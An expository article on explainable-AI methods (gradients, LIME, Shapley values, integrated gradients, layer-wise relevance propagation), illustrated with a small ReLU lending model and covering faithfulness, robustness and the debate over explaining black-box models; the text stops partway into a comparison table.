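# Explanations derived from a model's own structure: how they work, how they are attacked, and whether they help people judge the model

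## What it means to explain a model's output

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to show people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Explanations are needed because developers don't write the rules that a modern image classifier or credit model follows. A training procedure instead adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. There are sometimes billions of parameters, and people can't read them as reasons for an output. A short decision tree, however, needs no separate explanation, because anyone can follow its branches to the answer. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) described decision trees as the only classifiers of the time that came with an explanation for each individual case, and proposed a procedure for producing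 such explanations for any other classifier.

Post-hoc methods explain a model after training, when its designers did not plan for explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast these methods with interpretable models, whose designers specify the decision logic openly and keep it small enough for a person to follow. They prefer interpretable models where these are feasible. Many current systems, including large language models, have no interpretable alternative, so post-hoc methods are often the only ones available. Some post-hoc methods compute the explanation from the model's own parameters and internal values, while others fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the original and explain the surrogate.

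### Model, score and gradient

A trained model is a function f that takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph or the details on a loan application, and returns a score. A fixed rule then turns the score into a decision, such as approving the loan if the score is above a threshold or labeling the photograph with the highest-scoring class. Explanations often concern the score rather than the decision. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) studied a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They used each class's raw score rather than the probability computed from all 1,000 scores, because a class's probability also rises when the scores of the other classes fall.

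A lending model with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2)

Here x1 is an income score and x2 a savings score, both positive, and the lender approves an application if the model's output is above 1. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. It is a standard component of neural networks, and the lending model is a very small neural network. One internal unit computes ReLU(x1 − x2), another computes ReLU(x2), and the output is their sum.

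ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, so a network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and inside each region the network computes one weighted sum plus a constant. The lending model has two such regions. Where income is higher than savings, the score is (x1 − x2) + x2, which is x1. Where savings are higher, ReLU(x1 − x2) is zero and the score is x2. The model therefore returns the larger of the two inputs.

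The simplest explanation to compute from a model like this is its gradient, a list with one number per input. Each number is the rate at which the score changes when that input rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues motivate the gradient by first considering a class score that is a weighted sum of the pixels. In that case, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. Very close to any one image, a deep network behaves almost like such a sum, with the gradient as its weights. Computing the gradient takes only one pass backwards through the network, from the score to the pixels.

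Baehrens and colleagues had already defined an explanation as the gradient of the model's probability for the positive class. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the absolute value shows how strongly.

The derivative of ReLU is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative. (It has no derivative at exactly zero, where the formula that Simonyan and colleagues use puts 0.) The lending model's rate of change with respect to income, x1, is therefore 1 if x1 is greater than savings, x2, and 0 if it is smaller. Savings enter the model twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus. When income is higher, the two effects cancel, so the rate of change with respect to savings is −1 + 1 = 0. When savings are higher, only the plus term contributes and the rate is 1.

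Consider two applicants, A and B, whose numbers are almost the same.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Income score x1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Savings score x2 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0.01 | 0 |
| ReLU(x2) | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Score f | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Decision | approve | approve |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Natural reading | "income decided" | "savings decided" |

A and B differ by 0.01 in each input. They get the same score and the same decision from the lender, but A's gradient is nonzero only for income and B's only for savings.

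A gradient is computed for one input, so it is called a local explanation. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) gives loan approval as a standard case for local explanations, because somebody has to justify a specific decision to a specific person. Local explanations can also show differences that averaging over the data would cancel out. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species, which were grouped into one "other" class. Their explanation vectors showed that *Iris setosa* differed from *Iris versicolor* by having smaller petals and *Iris virginica* by having larger ones.

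### Attribution

The gradient is one example of an attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes every explanation of this type as a vector with one entry per input dimension. For images, software usually displays the vector as a heat map over the picture.

Some papers use "explanation" more narrowly, to mean a feature's contribution to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines the task as choosing one output of the network and determining how much each input feature contributed to it. In *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) state the usual condition that the contributions of all the features add up to the model's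 output.

Contribution and sensitivity can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a paper on neural networks in geoscience, illustrates this with the function sin(X1) + cos(X2) at the point where both inputs are zero. The rate of change is 1 for X1 and 0 for X2, so only X1 matters by sensitivity. But the output is 0 + 1, and all of it comes from the X2 term. The two quantities also have different units, since a contribution is measured in units of the output and a sensitivity in units of output per unit of input.

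Likewise, in the loan example, Applicant A's gradient of (1, 0) means that a little more income would raise the score and a little more savings would not. It does not divide the 1.01 points between income and savings, so concluding that "income decided" goes beyond the derivative. People often draw this conclusion because a ranked list of features looks like a list of reasons.

### Adversarial perturbations

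A perturbation is a small change to an input, with its size measured by a stated distance. An adversarial perturbation, in the original sense, is one chosen to change the model's prediction. For example, reducing applicant A's income by 0.01 changes the inputs to (1.00, 1.00). The score falls to 1.00, which is no longer above the threshold, so the lender declines.

A model's decision on a borderline loan is easy to change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that an image classifier's output was just as easy to change even when the image was not borderline. For a given image, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign it to a wrong class they had chosen, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They always found a change that was hard to see. In one set of examples, the network classified altered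 photographs of various things as "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples.

Random noise is far less effective at fooling a classifier than distortions designed to fool it. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero with designed distortions whose standard deviation was about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier's accuracy was still 51%. The direction of the change therefore matters much more than its size. The gradient supplies a good direction, so an attacker can use the same derivative that serves as an explanation to choose which inputs to change and which way.

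Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples mainly on how close to linear the networks are. In a weighted sum over many thousands of pixels, tiny changes that all push the score the same way add up to a large one. More recent theory suggests that the vulnerability does not depend on a fault in training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, analysed convolutional networks with random, untrained weights. They proved that a single step along the gradient flips a two-class decision with probability at least 0.95. For a typical input of d numbers, the step's length is on the order of the input's length divided by √d. With a million numbers, that is about a thousandth of the input's length, up to a constant that depends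 on the architecture. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and a smooth function in place of ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result also holds for ReLU, and earlier work had proved a similar result for simpler, fully connected ReLU networks.

### Three questions about an explanation

An explanation is usually called faithful, or said to have fidelity, if it describes what the model computes. According to Subhash and colleagues, this matters in practice because people who have a false or partial account of how a model works draw wrong conclusions from it and act on them.

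An explanation is robust if it changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays about the same. An attacker may try to change the explanation without changing the prediction. In Baniecki and Biecek's notation, an ordinary adversarial attack replaces x with a nearby x′ so that f(x) ≠ f(x′), whereas an attack on the explanation g keeps f(x) ≈ f(x′) and makes g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′). Moving from applicant A to applicant B changes the explanation in this way. Subhash and colleagues point out that robustness matters even without an attacker, because people tend to assume that an explanation they have seen for one case also holds for another that looks the same to them.

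A correct explanation may not help the person who reads it. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. The map is of little use if the radiologist had already found the lesion and the map adds nothing about risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next. A correct explanation can also do harm. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) cites studies of people working with AI in which explanations that did not suit the reader led to misplaced reliance on the model, even though the underlying evidence was technically right.

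A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the other two. A program that printed "income decided" for every loan applicant would be perfectly robust, since no tampering with the inputs could change its message, but it would be wrong about applicant B. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most uses but rarely sufficient. They make an exception for a reader who only needs to know whether to rely on a particular output.

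Dhar and colleagues sort the people who need explanations into four groups with different needs. Developers know the technology better than the subject matter, and want to find and fix faults. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, know the subject matter better than the technology, and use the output to help make a decision. Validators, such as auditors and compliance officers, check for fairness, robustness and compliance with the rules. The people subject to the decision often have neither kind of knowledge, and want to understand or contest it. In some places they have a legal right to reasons. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, also notes that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation automatically gives its recipient what they need.

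All four groups can have a stake in the same loan. A developer might check whether the two internal units behave as intended, and a loan officer might check whether the result fits what a banker knows about credit. An applicant wants to know what to change. For that purpose, Subhash and colleagues note, a list of features must contain no false positives, so that acting on any listed feature should change the output. A scientist looking for new leads may prefer a longer list with some errors, because experts can remove them later. Financial regulators also have an interest. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, calls explainability essential for accountability, regulatory compliance and consumer trust, and warns that complex models are often difficult to explain.

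Researchers have not given the three questions equal attention. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a study with users. These figures are rough because they reflect what the papers claimed, the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand (and agreed with 88% of them), and the sample leaves out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Of these, 70.6% had used feature attribution, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good.

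## Explanations taken from the model and explanations taken from a substitute

A bank can explain its lending model by working from the model's formula. The gradient in the loan example comes from the formula, so it is a model-derived explanation. The bank can also explain the model without using the formula, by feeding it made-up applicants and studying the scores it returns. If the bank fits a second model, called a surrogate, to those scores and explains that model, the result is a surrogate explanation.

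*SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's survey of attacks on explanations, draws a similar distinction based on what a method can access. A white-box method uses the input and the model's parameters. A black-box method can only query the model, submitting inputs and recording the outputs. Black-box methods therefore work on any model, including one whose owner keeps the formula secret.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a widely used surrogate method. It has five steps:

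1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. Mark each part 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent.
2. Make many altered copies of the input by switching off random parts, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Distant copies then count for little.
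5. Select a limited number of parts and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded scores from them, by weighted least squares. The slopes of the linear model are the explanation.

This procedure can expose a fault in a model without reading its parameters. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high importance to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, in which "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

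Ribeiro and colleagues also describe where the method fails. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole picture. If the score is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear fit, so they suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing users the result. The random copies also introduce error. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the several kinds of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

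The lending model's inputs are two continuous numbers, so a simpler version of LIME is enough. It samples many made-up applicants around applicant A, who has an income score of 1.01 and a savings score of 1.00, using normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.1. It then fits a linear model to the lending model's outputs for these applicants, without distance weights. The slopes are about 0.53 for income and 0.47 for savings, whereas the gradient at A is (1, 0).

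The two explanations differ because they cover neighbourhoods of different sizes. About 47% of the made-up applicants have more savings than income, and for them the model returns the savings score. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the linear fit's slopes would be about (0.76, 0.24), and with 0.001 they would be practically (1, 0). Both explanations are correct, the gradient for the score at A and the linear fit for the average trend around it.

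### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values divide the model's score among its input features. They come from game theory, where they are used to share a team's winnings among its players. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) gives a simple form of the definition, in which features are added one at a time, starting from none, and each addition changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

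With two features there are only two orders. Suppose that an absent feature counts as zero, so that the score starts at 0. If A's income arrives first, the score rises to 1.01, and savings then add nothing. If savings arrive first, the score rises to 1.00, and income adds 0.01. The Shapley values are therefore:

- Income: (1.01 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.51
- Savings: (0 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.50

The two values for applicant A add up to A's score of 1.01. Applicant B has the same two numbers swapped, and the values are 0.50 for income and 0.51 for savings. Each value changes by only 0.01 between the two applicants, while the gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The method that doesn't use the model's internals is steadier here, although a bank that reported only the top feature would still tell A "income" and B "savings".

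This steadiness depends on what "absent" means. If the bank instead compares each applicant with a typical one who scores 1.00 on both inputs, the Shapley values are (0.01, 0) for A and (0, 0.01) for B, and all the credit again switches from income to savings. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three common choices: the analyst can set absent features to one fixed reference value, as above, fill them in with values drawn from a reference group, or average the model's output over cases that share the features still present. The last two give the same Shapley values only if the features are statistically independent, which income and savings rarely are. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should report theirs.

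Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected Shapley values to LIME. They considered attributions that give each feature a number in a linear formula, and asked for three properties. The numbers plus a base value must equal the model's output, which they call local accuracy. An absent feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its number must not fall. Among these attributions, only Shapley values have all three. LIME's usual weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, do not produce Shapley values.

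Other weights do. KernelSHAP is a LIME-style regression in which a subset of k features out of M gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty subset and for the full one, which forces the fit to match the base value and the actual output exactly. In the loan example, the two values φ1 (income) and φ2 (savings) must therefore add up to 1.01. Income alone scores 1.01, savings alone score 1.00, and both of these subsets have a weight of ½. The regression looks for the values that minimise

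½(1.01 − φ1)² + ½(1.00 − φ2)²

and the solution is again φ1 = 0.51 and φ2 = 0.50.

*A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains that KernelSHAP is exact if it uses the expected prediction for every subset of features. Two features have four subsets, but 30 have more than a billion, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a selection of subsets and returns an estimate.

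### Three senses of "tied to the model"

People who prefer explanations that come "from the model itself" may mean any of three things. The first is that the method reads the model's parameters, which is what Noppel and Wressnegger mean by "white-box". The second is that the numbers in the explanation account exactly for the output, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy and Sarpong and Commey call completeness. The third is that the explanation is a step in the computation, like the branches of a decision tree. Subhash and colleagues treat the explanation of an inherently interpretable model as identical to the model.

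A method can meet one of these conditions and fail another, as four explanations of applicant A's score show.

| Explanation | Reads the parameters | Accounts exactly for the 1.01 | Is a step in the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (1, 0) | yes | no | no |
| Linear fit with slopes (0.53, 0.47) | no | no, the fit gives 1.06 | no |
| Shapley values (0.51, 0.50) from queries | no | yes | no |
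| Values of the two internal units (0.01, 1.00) | yes | yes | yes |

The linear fit overshoots because the model returns the larger of two numbers, and among applicants scattered around A the larger number is on average about 1.06. The two internal units meet all three conditions, but they don't divide the score between income and savings because both units use savings. Attention weights set how much a language model draws on each word when it processes another. They are a step in the computation, but they don't add up to the output.

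Some methods read a model's parameters to get numbers that queries could also supply. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so anyone who can see the weights can calculate it directly. Lundberg and Lee also give a shortcut for functions that return the largest of their inputs, as the lending model does. *RKHS-SHAP* (2021) provides an efficient algorithm for kernel methods, which are models that compare inputs with one another. "White box" and "black box" therefore describe how someone obtained an explanation, and the same quantity can come from either approach.

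### The averaged gradient and a form of LIME

SmoothGrad is a white-box method. It adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy and averages the results. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, compared it with a black-box method that they call C-LIME, or continuous LIME. They proved that if both methods use the same normally distributed noise, their expected explanations are identical. When the noise has variance σ² in every feature, the number for feature i is

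cov(f(a), aᵢ) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the input and cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together.

In the loan example, when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 53% of the noisy copies of applicant A have more income than savings, and their gradient is (1, 0). The other 47% have the gradient (0, 1). The average gradient is (0.53, 0.47), which matches the slopes of the linear fit.

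C-LIME is simpler than LIME. It works on continuous features, leaves out the distance weights because most normally distributed copies are already close to the input, always fits a linear model, and doesn't limit the number of features. The proof doesn't cover the version of LIME that switches off words and patches. The proof also describes the average over unlimited samples, but when Agarwal and colleagues tested the two explanations, they agreed closely from about 100 samples. The tests used small neural networks on simulated data, bankruptcies of Polish companies and visits to online shops.

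In this case, access to the parameters saves work without changing the explanation. SmoothGrad gets a slope for every feature from one backward pass, while C-LIME gets only one score from each query. In Agarwal and colleagues' proofs, the number of samples required grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, and slightly faster than linearly for C-LIME.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

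Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and similar users should give up black boxes wherever they can use interpretable models. By an explanation she means a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. Her argument has four steps:

1. If an explanation were completely faithful to what the model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original.
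2. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time.
3. Users who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them, and so cannot trust the model either.
4. Interpretable models are usually just as accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, so there is seldom a reason to accept this risk.

Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded most of step 1. They wrote that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, and asked only that it match the model's behaviour near the input. An explanation can also be true but incomplete. For example, "The score equals the income score as long as income is higher than savings" is exactly right about the lending model, but covers only one of its two regions. Rudin answers that partial explanations often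 omit what matters. In her example, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost alike, so they can't show why the network prefers one label to the other.

The 90% in step 2 applies only to explanations that make predictions. Surrogates do, but as Subhash and colleagues point out, a list of attributions does not by itself predict anything. A gradient, for example, has no rate of agreement with the model.

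High agreement between a surrogate and a model doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to approximate a model that doesn't take race as an input. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) proposes calling such surrogates summary statistics of the predictions.

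A substitute can match the model on every ordinary input and still differ from it on others. The rule "take the larger of income and savings" gives the lending network's exact score for every pair of positive inputs. But if a data error produced an income of 1 and savings of −0.5, the rule would give 1 and the network 1.5. LIME and SHAP query models on artificial inputs, and in 2020 Slack and colleagues fooled both methods by exploiting the difference between artificial and real inputs.

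Several philosophers reject step 3. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that scientists have never required their models to be strictly true. They deliberately distort their theories to make them usable, a practice called idealization, and Sullivan tries to distinguish explanations that idealize from those that deceive. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, likewise compares methods such as LIME to idealized scientific models. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and that people rely on those reasons anyway. In their view, an approximate explanation can still help a doctor anticipate how a system's output will change with its input.

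Hatherley and colleagues also describe a case that counts against their own argument. A manager turns down a proposal and blames the budget, but really fears for their own role. The budget may be a good justification, but finding more money would not change the decision. A rejected loan applicant who acts on an inaccurate explanation is in the same position. Idealization is a better defence when users want a rough picture of a model and can check where it fails. Physicists usually know when they can't ignore friction, but a person who receives one LIME explanation has little to check it with except the measure of fit, if anyone reports it.

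The comparison with science has another limit. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model describes only the model. The explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the world, but confirming it takes outside evidence, such as an experiment or an established theory. For example, a correct explanation of why a model approves certain borrowers doesn't establish why those borrowers repay.

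For step 4, Rudin cites a machine-learned list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions, but only when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. That condition seems reasonable for loans and criminal records, and it means the ban would not cover large language models, which have no interpretable equivalent.

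Interpretable models have their own problems. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that developers can't add built-in interpretability to a system already in use, and cites a study of two public policy areas in which interpretable models were not necessarily easier to explain than black boxes. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) points out that researchers later found that several supposedly interpretable designs, including attention, gave unfaithful explanations. Built-in explanations therefore need testing as much as post-hoc ones do. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) calls for researchers to validate post-hoc methods systematically instead of abandoning them.

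## Tracing an output through gradients, relevance and attention

A network built from weighted sums and ReLUs is linear inside each region of its input space, so anyone who has the parameters can calculate an exact formula for the score near a given input, without sampling or fitting. Several widely used model-derived methods turn this formula, or a series of such formulas, into one number per feature.

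### The exact formula inside one region

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, call their version of the calculation OpenBox. It runs the input through the network and records which ReLU units are on (with a positive input) and which are off. For a fixed on/off pattern, each ReLU just multiplies its input by 1 or 0, and the layers collapse into one weighted sum:

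score = w · x + b

In a network with one hidden layer, w is the sum, over the units that are on, of each unit's input weights multiplied by its output weight. The constant b comes from the biases, fixed numbers that many networks add at each unit.

In the lending model, the first hidden unit has weights (1, −1) on income and savings, and the second has weights (0, 1). Both feed the output with weight 1, and there are no biases. Applicant A has an income score of 1.01 and a savings score of 1.00, so both units are on and the gradient is w = (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0). Applicant B has an income score of 1.00 and a savings score of 1.01, so only the second unit is on and the gradient is w = (0, 1).

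All inputs with the same on/off pattern form a region with flat sides, and crossing a side switches one unit on or off. Chu and colleagues therefore explain an output by the weights inside the region and the conditions that put the input there. For applicant A, the score equals income as long as income is above savings and savings are above zero.

The number of possible patterns doubles with each added unit, but a dataset may use few of them. One of Chu and colleagues' networks had ten hidden units and therefore 1,024 possible patterns, but 8,000 training pictures of ankle boots and bags used only 78. The region formulas reproduced the network's predictions exactly, while LIME's linear models did not. But only about half of the pictures tested had exactly the same explanation weights as their nearest neighbour, because many neighbours lay in another region. LIME's explanations were even less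 consistent between neighbours.

A region's formula can also mislead people about the decision. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, show that a gradient sometimes points towards a decision boundary that doesn't exist, because it extends the formula beyond its region. For an applicant with an income of 1.5 and savings of 1.2, the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that the lender would decline if income fell to 1. But the model would then return the savings score of 1.2, so the lender would still approve.

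The gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so it can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input and increasing it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

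### Gradient times input

Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the value of its feature gives

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is the feature's term in the region's weighted sum and has the same units as the score. Applicant A gets (1.01 × 1, 1.00 × 0) = (1.01, 0), which adds up to the score of 1.01. Applicant B gets (0, 1.01).

An attribution is complete if its numbers add up to the score, or to the difference between the score and that of a stated reference input. Gradient times input is complete for a ReLU network without biases, because b is zero in every region and the score is exactly w · x. Sarpong and Commey are therefore too strict in listing it as complete only for linear models. If the network has biases, gradient times input leaves out b. In the flat example above, it is 0 although the score is 1, because the whole score comes from the bias. The FullGrad method adds the bias terms back.

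Gradient times input gives no credit to any feature whose value is zero, so it treats zero as the absence of that feature. This may suit a savings score but not a temperature in degrees Celsius.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, makes the reference explicit. The analyst chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradient along the way:

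IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the distance covered. Each number is the part of the change in score since the baseline that came from changing feature i, if all the features change together at a steady pace.

The attributions are complete because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, the score's rate of change with respect to α is the sum over features of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) times the gradient's entry for that feature. Integrating each term from α = 0 to α = 1 gives that feature's attribution, and integrating the whole sum gives f(x) − f(x′), so the attributions add up to this difference.

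With a baseline of (0, 0), the line to applicant A passes through inputs such as (0.505, 0.500). Income is always the higher of the two values along this line, so the gradient stays at (1, 0) and the attribution is (1.01, 0). The attribution for applicant B is (0, 1.01).

Software approximates the integral by averaging gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct one, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the total and add points if it is off.

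The choice of baseline can determine which input gets the most credit. Suppose the bank instead compares applicants with someone who has no income and a savings score of 0.5. Savings are higher than income along the first 98% of the line from (0, 0.5) to applicant A. Wang and colleagues describe integrated gradients in a ReLU network as a sum of the regions' gradients, each weighted by the length of the path inside that region. Applicant A's savings therefore get 0.49 and income gets 0.02. The total, 0.51, is the difference between A's score and the baseline's, but almost all the credit has moved from income to savings.

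Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal. A black image often meets both conditions, but any black pixel in the input then has xᵢ − xᵢ′ = 0 and gets no credit, even if the model relies on that pixel being dark. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives, including a blurred copy of the image and an average over many real inputs.

The straight-line path is also a choice. Shapley values with a zero baseline average over paths that change one feature at a time, which is why they give applicant A (0.51, 0.50) instead of (1.01, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective", but they object that the one-at-a-time paths pass through combinations of features that may never have appeared in the training data.

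Their main argument for the straight line is symmetry, the principle that two features should get equal credit if they play the same role in the function and have equal values. They claimed that no other single path guarantees this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but they prove that other lists of properties do uniquely identify the method. Newer versions bend the path to suit the model, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that they all stay complete but may lose symmetry.

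Despite these disputes, researchers have used the method to find faults in models. In a chemistry model, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in one molecule got identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. They traced this to a design flaw that kept the network from fully combining its information on atoms and pairs of atoms. In a model that classifies questions, the attributions showed that the name "charles" pushed the prediction towards "yes/no question".

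### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and divides it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a conservation condition: the relevance in every layer must add up to the score. Their basic rule divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to it:

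Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here Rₖ is the relevance of unit k, aᵢ is the value of its input i, and wᵢₖ is the weight between them. An input's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the units it feeds.

For applicant A, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The score of 1.01 is the sum of the two hidden units' values, so the first unit receives 0.01 and the second receives 1.00.
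2. The first unit computed 1.01 − 1.00 = 0.01. Income's share of its relevance is 0.01 × 1.01/0.01 = 1.01, and savings' share is 0.01 × (−1.00)/0.01 = −1.00.
3. The second unit depends only on savings, which receive its whole 1.00.
4. Income ends with 1.01, and savings end with −1.00 + 1.00 = 0.

For applicant B, the first unit is off and has no relevance, and the second sends 1.01 to savings. Both results equal gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey list this as a general result for ReLU networks without biases, provided that the same basic rule is applied at every layer.

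The division in step 2 is unstable because the unit's inputs nearly cancel, and if they cancel exactly, the rule divides by zero. Practitioners therefore add a small constant ε to the size of the denominator, which gives the ε-rule. If ε is 0.01 at every step, applicant A's result changes to (0.50, 0.49), which adds up to 0.99 instead of 1.01. Half of the credit has moved from income to savings, even though ε was added for numerical safety.

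LRP results can also depend on how a developer wrote the network. For positive inputs, ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(x1) gives the same scores as the original lending model, but with the same ε, applicant A's LRP result becomes (0.99, 0). Two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. Gradients and integrated gradients have this property. Sarpong and Commey say LRP has it under standard rules, but Sundararajan and colleagues had already published a pair of equivalent networks with different LRP results.

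LRP needs no explicit baseline, but the user must choose a rule for each layer. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, used the ε-rule with ε = 1 in the classification layer and a different rule in the convolutional layers below it. The resulting heat map shows how the score divides among the pixels under those rules.

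### Completeness and stability

Completeness and conservation fix only the total of the contributions. Bach and colleagues warned that a decomposition with the correct total is neither unique nor necessarily meaningful. Their example divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. If one feature adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 2, the score is 1, and this rule gives them 0.6 and 0.4. These values add up to the score, but the second feature now appears to have raised it.

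A complete attribution can also change completely between two nearly identical inputs.

| Method | Applicant A | Applicant B | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
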